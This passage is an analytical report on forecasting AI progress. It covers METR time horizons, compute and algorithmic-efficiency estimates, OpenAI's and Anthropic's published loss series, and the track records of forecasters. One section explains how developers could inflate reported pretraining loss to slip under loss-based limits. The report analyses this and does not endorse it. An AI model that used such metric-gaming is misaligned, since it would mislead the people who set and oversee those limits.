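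The trend is good evidence that models will complete longer self-contained tasks in software and similar fields, where a program can check the result. It is much weaker evidence about whole jobs or unattended work. Suppose a small firm's month-end close takes its bookkeeper 16 hours. That is well under 27 hours, but the bookkeeper knows the firm, METR's tasks are not in accounting, and the owner needs far better than even odds of correct books. The close is also partly a collection of separate small tasks, so its total length is a poor measure of its difficulty. To forecast it by METR's method, someone would have to time bookkeepers on each of those tasks and test several generations of models on them.

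## Compute, better methods and developers' published loss figures

METR's trend will continue only if the causes that have lengthened time horizons so far persist. Analysts usually name two causes, which are more training compute and methods that achieve more with each unit of it. They usually call the second a rise in algorithmic efficiency, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Forecasters separate the two because compute depends on money, chips and electricity, while better methods depend on research.

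### Adding orders of magnitude

If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, a developer can keep the old budget and get a model that would previously have taken three times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers combine the two causes in one quantity:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

These factors become unwieldy over several years, so forecasters convert them to orders of magnitude (OOMs), or base-10 logarithms, which they can add instead of multiplying. A tenfold increase is 1 OOM, a hundredfold increase is 2, and a threefold increase is 0.48. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× (0.70 OOMs) a year since 2020. If efficiency also rises 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× (1.18 OOMs) a year.

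Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a widely read forecast on such sums in the essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner first counted the OOMs between GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4, from 2023, then projected the next four years or so:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Better methods | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
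| Total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

Aschenbrenner also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools and more time to reason, but he left these gains out of the total. The two totals are similar, so he predicted a second jump about as large as the first, which he likened to the step from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. On this argument, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

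The weak point in the essay is its conversion of OOMs into ability. Five more OOMs might take models from the level of a good student to that of a researcher, but only the analogy supports that, and no benchmark or scaling law links OOMs to those levels of ability. The essay's claims about military advantage need another kind of evidence.

### Why efficiency estimates range from 3× to 60×

The forecast also depends on how fast methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates this rate for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues later estimated it from the capability index, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated it for a paper on time horizons. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published in December 2025.

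| Estimate | Gain per year | In OOMs | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 0.5 | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 0.5 | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 0.8 | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 1.2 | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 57× | 1.8 | As above |

Over three years, a rate of 3× a year adds 1.4 orders of magnitude and a rate of 57× a year adds 5.3, so the choice of estimate can affect a forecast more than any assumption about data centres.

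The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 3× figure for 2012 to 2023 covers only pretraining. The higher estimates use benchmark scores, which later training also improves. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the improvement from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold gain in efficiency on some benchmarks.

MIRI's figures measure how quickly the compute needed for an *existing* level of ability falls, whereas a forecast about the next frontier model depends on how far better methods raise the highest level. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because a strong model can generate training data for smaller ones, and because rivals know the goal is achievable. DistilBERT, a small model that its developers trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute. That kind of imitation greatly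 reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the one it copies.

The data are also thin. For each level of ability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The slopes ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest line rests on six models released within seven months, and without it the weighted mean drops from 57× to about 25×. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable for this reason, but predicted that the compute needed for one level of ability would fall thirteenfold over the next year.

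Other estimates often rely on the false assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's post, the writer concedes that this assumption could have made progress look as much as nine times too fast in one of his own papers. Agreement among estimates can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of annual progress: 2.8× (the necessary compute halves every eight months), 4× (a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) and 3× (from the prices of open models). Amodei's figure has no published calculation behind it, and the other two measure different things.

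More fundamentally, compute and methods may not be separate causes. Epoch AI describes a study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP and combined with later improvements, the gain exceeds 20,000 times. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla balance between model size and data. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising while researchers invent little, because developers apply a few old ideas at larger scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains attributed to better methods.

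The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Better data probably also explains much of the progress, since abilities improved over the year before Epoch AI's post without much growth in training compute. The best guess in that post for progress across all stages of training is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

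In December 2026 Anthropic provided a rare check on the compute part of these calculations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

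Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew 5× a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the largest runs would use about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. Anthropic has therefore advanced the frontier with at most about an eightieth of the compute that trend implies.

The statement is qualified by "most", so it is consistent with Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN. Nesov had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 models and has now cut that estimate to roughly a quarter of that. The statement's figure also describes individual training runs. Epoch AI notes that the usual way of counting leaves out the compute spent on a larger model that helped to train a smaller one.

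Wrong compute estimates distort the split between compute and better methods more than they distort the overall trend. Suppose a new model's ability corresponds to 100 times GPT-4's effective compute. An analyst who believes it used 15 times GPT-4's compute will attribute the remaining factor of 6.7 to better methods. If the true figure is 4 times, methods contributed a factor of 25. The model's ability is the same in both cases, but an analyst who knows the true figure should worry less about a shortage of chips for the next training run and more about whether research will keep producing gains.

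Kaplan goes further. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. Compute would still matter, because developers also need it for experiments, generating data and RL. But the size of the final run would be a poor guide to a model's ability, so a forecast based only on that size would fail.

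The forecasts in *Situational Awareness* look mixed on this evidence. Aschenbrenner expected clusters of about a gigawatt in 2026, and Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching that. Training runs have grown less than data centres. He expected them to use two to three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 by the end of 2027, which is 2 × 10^27 to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large run, which it has delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, just below that range.

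Faster progress in methods may have made up the difference, but the efficiency estimates are too imprecise to show it. A frontier model trained with 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP used 0.7 to 1.2 OOMs more compute than GPT-4. If methods improve at 3× a year, the combined gain from compute and methods would reach 2.5 to 3 OOMs by the end of 2026, well short of Aschenbrenner's pace. At 10× a year, it would reach 4.4 to 4.9 OOMs, a year ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. The prediction about AI researchers has held up better than the calculation behind it, since models now do a growing share of the leading developers' research. This supports Aschenbrenner's judgement but does little to validate the counting of OOMs.

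### OpenAI's loss series

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of secret compute because it measures the result of a training run, not its inputs. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use loss, along with other measures, to set common limits on their progress. He judged that this justified showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

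The series gives log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. The last column below converts it back to a typical probability. The rounded figures for the first two models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
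| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

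Alongside the series, Pachocki forecast "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. A model at about 0.76 had already begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. It is easy to check whether a model reaches the forecast loss, but the forecast gives no task or threshold for judging its capabilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

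Even the date at which OpenAI reaches that window depends on which part of the past a forecaster extends. Starting from 0.732 in November 2026:

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Months to reach 0.70 | Months to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.041 (average from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 9 | 15 |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 17 | 28 |

The middle row is the right one if the steep fall came from OpenAI catching up on delayed work. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at almost exactly that time. OpenAI could then have used its spare compute for one or two larger runs before GPT-6.2 Astra. On this view, the slope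 since February reflects OpenAI clearing a backlog, so it is a poor guide to 2027.

Other critics doubt the measurements. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. One possible cause is that newer models train on more code, so their loss on code falls faster than their general ability rises. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested this on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, all written after the models' training data ended. The choice of text made little difference to the relationship between loss and ability. This weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models may behave differently.

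OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the series doesn't correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to use fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. An uncorrected series would therefore make the trend up to GPT-4o look too flat and exaggerate the bend, but a change made in 2024 can't explain the fall in 2026.

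### Why loss and ability come apart

Anthropic answered with its own series. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit because it doesn't reflect RL. The figures 机器之心 reports clearly support his objection. AECI is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
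| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would have put them in the wrong order. Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by compute would also have misordered them. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, which is why OpenAI's figures are around 0.9 and Anthropic's around 0.3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the AECI scores also come from different test configurations, so small gaps between the companies'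 models mean little.

Anthropic's loss curve bent less sharply than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1, in March 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview, in April 2026, to an internal model in November. The later rate is 2.4 times the earlier one, but the comparison favors the later period because that period ends with an unreleased model. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report written by AI, METR thinks part of the contrast between the companies arises because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A backlog at OpenAI would produce this pattern, but both companies sped up, so a backlog at one of them is probably not the whole explanation.

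Another puzzle is that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break corresponding to OpenAI's sudden improvement in loss. Techkoll describes a December 5 note in which METR researchers offered a possible explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Both indices let models write at length, so a model that gets better at using extra tokens can score higher with almost the same loss. OpenAI's progress would then have come mostly from longer reasoning until 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, with overall capability rising fairly steadily throughout.

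METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its reports receive. A fairly simple test would be to give every model the same small allowance of tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores should then show a break in 2026 much like the one in loss. For now, the series does not support a forecast that OpenAI's models will improve seven times as fast as before.

Ivanov's formula for predicting an open-weight model's ECI from its loss and release date gives a rough idea of how much progress a loss forecast misses. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. The share could be quite different for closed models, whose developers have more compute for RL.

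Publishing the figures may also make them less useful. If developers adopt limits based on loss, they will have a reason to report high loss. Kaplan lists harmless-looking ways to raise it, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, which needn't hurt the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing by inflating it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

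### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues' paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connects these causes to METR's trend. In simplified form, the argument is:

H ∝ (A × C)^a and A ∝ C^b, so H ∝ C^(a(1 + b))

H is the time horizon, C is compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent a sets how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. The exponent b reflects the assumption that better methods come from experiments, which need compute too. Between 2019 and 2025 both compute and horizons grew at steady exponential rates, which fits this model. The model then implies that the two growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude, stay in proportion, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

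Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its own compute, which imply slower growth later in the decade. With those projections, the model predicts that a one-month horizon at an 80% success rate will arrive seven years later than a straight extension of the trend suggests.

The effect of tighter budgets is easy to work out. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year while compute rises 5×, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute every year. The table shows what the model implies if spending grows more slowly, for both of METR's main doubling times:

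| Growth in spending per year | Growth in compute per year | Doubling time, if now 7 months | Doubling time, if now 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 5× | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2× | 2.9× | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| None | 1.4× | 32 months | 16 months |

The model's result depends mostly on the assumption that better methods require more compute. By design, the model also excludes the case where AI researchers improve methods ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Events in 2026 are some evidence against strict proportionality. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but the model allows no other explanation. The model may still be right that progress slows when compute growth does, since Anthropic sped up while its total supply of compute was growing, and no leading developer has yet had to work with a fixed supply.

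A forecaster can put bounds on the answer by also assuming the opposite, that methods keep improving at 10× a year whatever happens to compute. If spending stopped growing now, effective compute would grow by about 1.2 OOMs a year instead of 1.7, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.3. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon a year later would be about 130 hours on this assumption and 45 hours under Whitfill and colleagues' model, compared with 270 hours if the trend continues.

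## Forecasters' records

Forecasts of METR's time horizon a year ahead differ sixfold, depending on their assumptions about compute. If we can't tell from the evidence which is right, it makes sense to ask who has judged such questions well in the past. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to give a partial answer.

### How to score a forecaster

The Brier score works for people's yes-or-no forecasts as well as for models' answers:

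score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong one scores 1. A forecaster's record is the average score over many questions.

A survey described in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) provides a small worked example. The 421 respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models during 2025. OpenAI did so in three areas and dropped a fourth from its framework. Epoch AI reports the median forecasts:

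| Area of risk | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The median forecast was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions, but the one miss hurt its score more than the two successes helped. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, though.

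Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p will score (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who correctly believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.30 instead of 0.21.

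Forecasters can give ranges for quantities such as benchmark scores. If their 90% ranges are well calibrated, nine in ten will contain the result. The ranges also need to be narrow enough to be informative, because a range of 0 to 100% contains every possible score.

A forecaster should also beat a simple rule, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend continues". One way to express this is:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / rule's error)

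A skill of 1 is perfect. At 0 the forecaster did no better than the rule, and below 0 the rule did better.

### Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022

A good record can be partly luck. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares two surveys in which Katja Grace asked AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did very well. Of the dozen milestones that could be judged by 2023, six came earlier than the researchers' median forecast and six later, and only one fell outside their 90% range.

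Grace repeated the questions in 2022, mostly with different researchers. This time nine milestones came early and none came late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had happened before the survey. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey ended, and the median forecasts for those five had been four to ten years.

The comparison is a little unfair to the 2022 group, because milestones reached within a year of a survey are bound to look early. Still, well-calibrated researchers should expect only about three of the 32 milestones to arrive before the date by which they gave them a 10% chance. Eight did, although five of those came from a single product.

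Alexander suggests that researchers tend to pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year is. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. A researcher who always answered "about six years" would have seemed accurate in 2016 but badly wrong in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, 169 people in all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened in AI:

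| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier scores are 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both scores are poor, but knowledge of the field helped.

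These forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they don't seem to underrate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the 38 questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, for which simple rules work well, so the rules' success is weaker evidence about AI, where trends have changed slope.

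The short-term results also don't help decide whose long-term views to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's respondents did much better on benchmarks. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were more bullish than most people. The survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, so the table gives the best scores after that announcement. The simple rule in the last column is "no change".

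| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |

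The median forecast missed by 20 points on Cybench and 7 on SWE-bench Verified, but its skill was lower on SWE-bench Verified because a forecast of no progress would have missed by only 9 points there. Epoch AI first described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, when the best known score was 66.3%. A later correction of that score to 72.6% doubled the forecast's error.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath also needs a qualification. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, people who answered before OpenAI announced o3 gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten. Those who answered later gave much higher figures. If the survey had run a few weeks earlier or later, this forecast could have been among its least accurate instead of its most accurate.

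Some respondents said they forecast low Cybench scores because they expected developers to avoid publishing high ones, which might suggest that their models were dangerous. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue scales up a recent period's revenue to a full year.) The survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion.

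The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast about as accurately overall as those who expected it later, so the survey doesn't show which group is more likely to be right about the long run.

### When AI would solve a famous problem

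The largest recorded miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their median estimate as about 2054. OpenAI's models solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

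Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That bias would make the predicted dates too early, so it can't explain a prediction that was 28 years too late. A median also doesn't show how sure the respondents were. A researcher who thought 2054 was the middle of a very wide range was less wrong than one who thought 2026 was impossible.

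The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel, LEAP, of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts said about 81% or more and another quarter about 30% or less.

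The panel's median forecast was a 60% chance of a solution by the end of 2040. The answer is now yes, which counts in the forecast's favor, but the forecast is also consistent with thinking a solution by September 2026 very unlikely. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would mean about 6% a year. This makes forecasts with distant deadlines hard to score, and a forecaster who wants credit for timing should give probabilities for several dates.

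In a survey from April and May 2026, both the panel's experts and its superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

### Hit rates without probabilities

Every edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its writers grade a year later. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

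A 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how unlikely the events were. The writers gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration. They deliberately choose bold predictions, noting that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

The writers also score their own predictions. Of the ten for the latest year, two were full hits and five were partial, so the year's score ranges from 20% to 70% depending on how much credit partial hits get. The reasons for the misses are more useful than the total. Many misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2023, for example, the writers predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which didn't happen within the year but did soon after. With half credit for partial hits, they scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour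 and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two categories had only four predictions each.

### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts came from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025:

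| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%; most people lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd 23%; the average well below | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours; Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
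| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts are the clearest failure, because models more than doubled Todd's figure a year before the deadline. On FrontierMath, Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was high for the panel, but AI Digest's respondents, who follow AI closely, had made a much better forecast months earlier, expecting 40% by the end of 2025. "Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore a slight overstatement.

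Todd gives several reasons why his forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also assumed that benchmark scores rose by a steady number of points, a choice of scale that also mattered in the FrontierMath backtest. In mathematics he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027.

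He thinks he had corrected the mistakes about trend and scale by the end of 2025. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may even be too high. Raising everyone's forecasts by a fixed amount because past ones were too low could therefore overshoot, especially for forecasters who have already adjusted.

The misses are also less independent than their number implies. Benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when models improve faster than expected, so one surprise can produce many errors at once. The errors did not extend to the wider economy, where Todd, like most of the others, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

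The results were partly different in an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, where Open Philanthropy found that participants had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Benchmark scores are the only category that forecasters have underestimated fairly consistently.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. Todd reports that events have so far moved at 70 to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison, although many readers had thought it absurdly aggressive. Its revenue forecast was too low. It has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

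If that pace continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That wouldn't necessarily mean the forecast had failed. The scenario describes the course of events its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later because such a project can run late in more ways than it can run early.

But the part of the story that can be scored is mostly about better models and growing companies. The dramatic later steps depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is much harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who estimated that AI sped up their coding by a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, by a factor of 4. The forecasters suspect that these estimates are too high. A good record up to 2026 makes the forecasters worth listening to, but it is weak evidence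 for the later steps, which haven't been tested yet.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Todd's judgement of company leaders is fairly kind. If they said something would happen in six months, it typically took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher, with one hit and four misses among the predictions it counts as settled. Three of the misses come from company leaders:

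- Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk: AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The hit is a prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

The two verdicts differ partly because the ledger's unnamed graders deliberately collect the most prominent predictions, which people remember and which are more likely to be extreme. The predictions' wording also matters. AI could write 90% of the code at one company years before it does so everywhere, and an agent could "join the workforce" by doing one task for one employer. A generous grader and a strict one could agree on the facts and still grade either claim differently.

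Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more specific prediction in January 2025. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within 12 to 18 months. OpenAI produced a solution to the fluid-flow problem 20 months later. Hassabis was wrong about the company but about right on the date, and far closer than the researchers who said 2054. LEAP panelists who gave a high probability often cited his statement, while those who gave a low one tended to ignore it or dismiss it as corporate talk.

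Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has also had hits and misses. In March 2024 he correctly predicted that the year would end without GPT-5, or with a disappointing one; OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. But he was wrong about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, forecast rapid progress in the field, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd credits Schmidt with being one of the few who foresaw that progress.

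Marcus's list for 2024 also included "no massive advance", which is much harder to score. That December, OpenAI announced o3, which did far better on FrontierMath than earlier models but wasn't yet on sale. A useful test of a vague prediction is to write down its opposite and ask which better describes what happened. If both seem defensible, the prediction shouldn't count for either side.

Leaders benefit from bold forecasts when they raise money or recruit staff. Sceptics have audiences who expect doubt, and their careers can depend on being right about a long-held position. These incentives don't show that a particular forecast is wrong. Leaders have information that outsiders lack, as Hassabis did, and some power to make their predictions come true.

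The format of the claims favours sceptics. A leader who predicts a breakthrough by a given year can be proved wrong when that year ends, but a critic who calls it a fantasy without giving a date can't be proved wrong until it happens. Even dated sceptical claims often say only that a breakthrough won't happen this year, which is usually right about any particular breakthrough. Sceptics deserve credit only if their forecasts are more accurate than assuming that nothing changes, and leaders only if theirs are more accurate than extending the trend.

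Wording alone can determine whether a forecast can be checked, as two quotations in *2025 in AI predictions* show. The journalist Kevin Roose expected at least one company to claim by 2026 or 2027 that it had created AGI. Anyone can check whether a company has made that claim, though not whether the claim is true. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines, and it is unclear what would prove that wrong.

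### Whether AI can forecast AI

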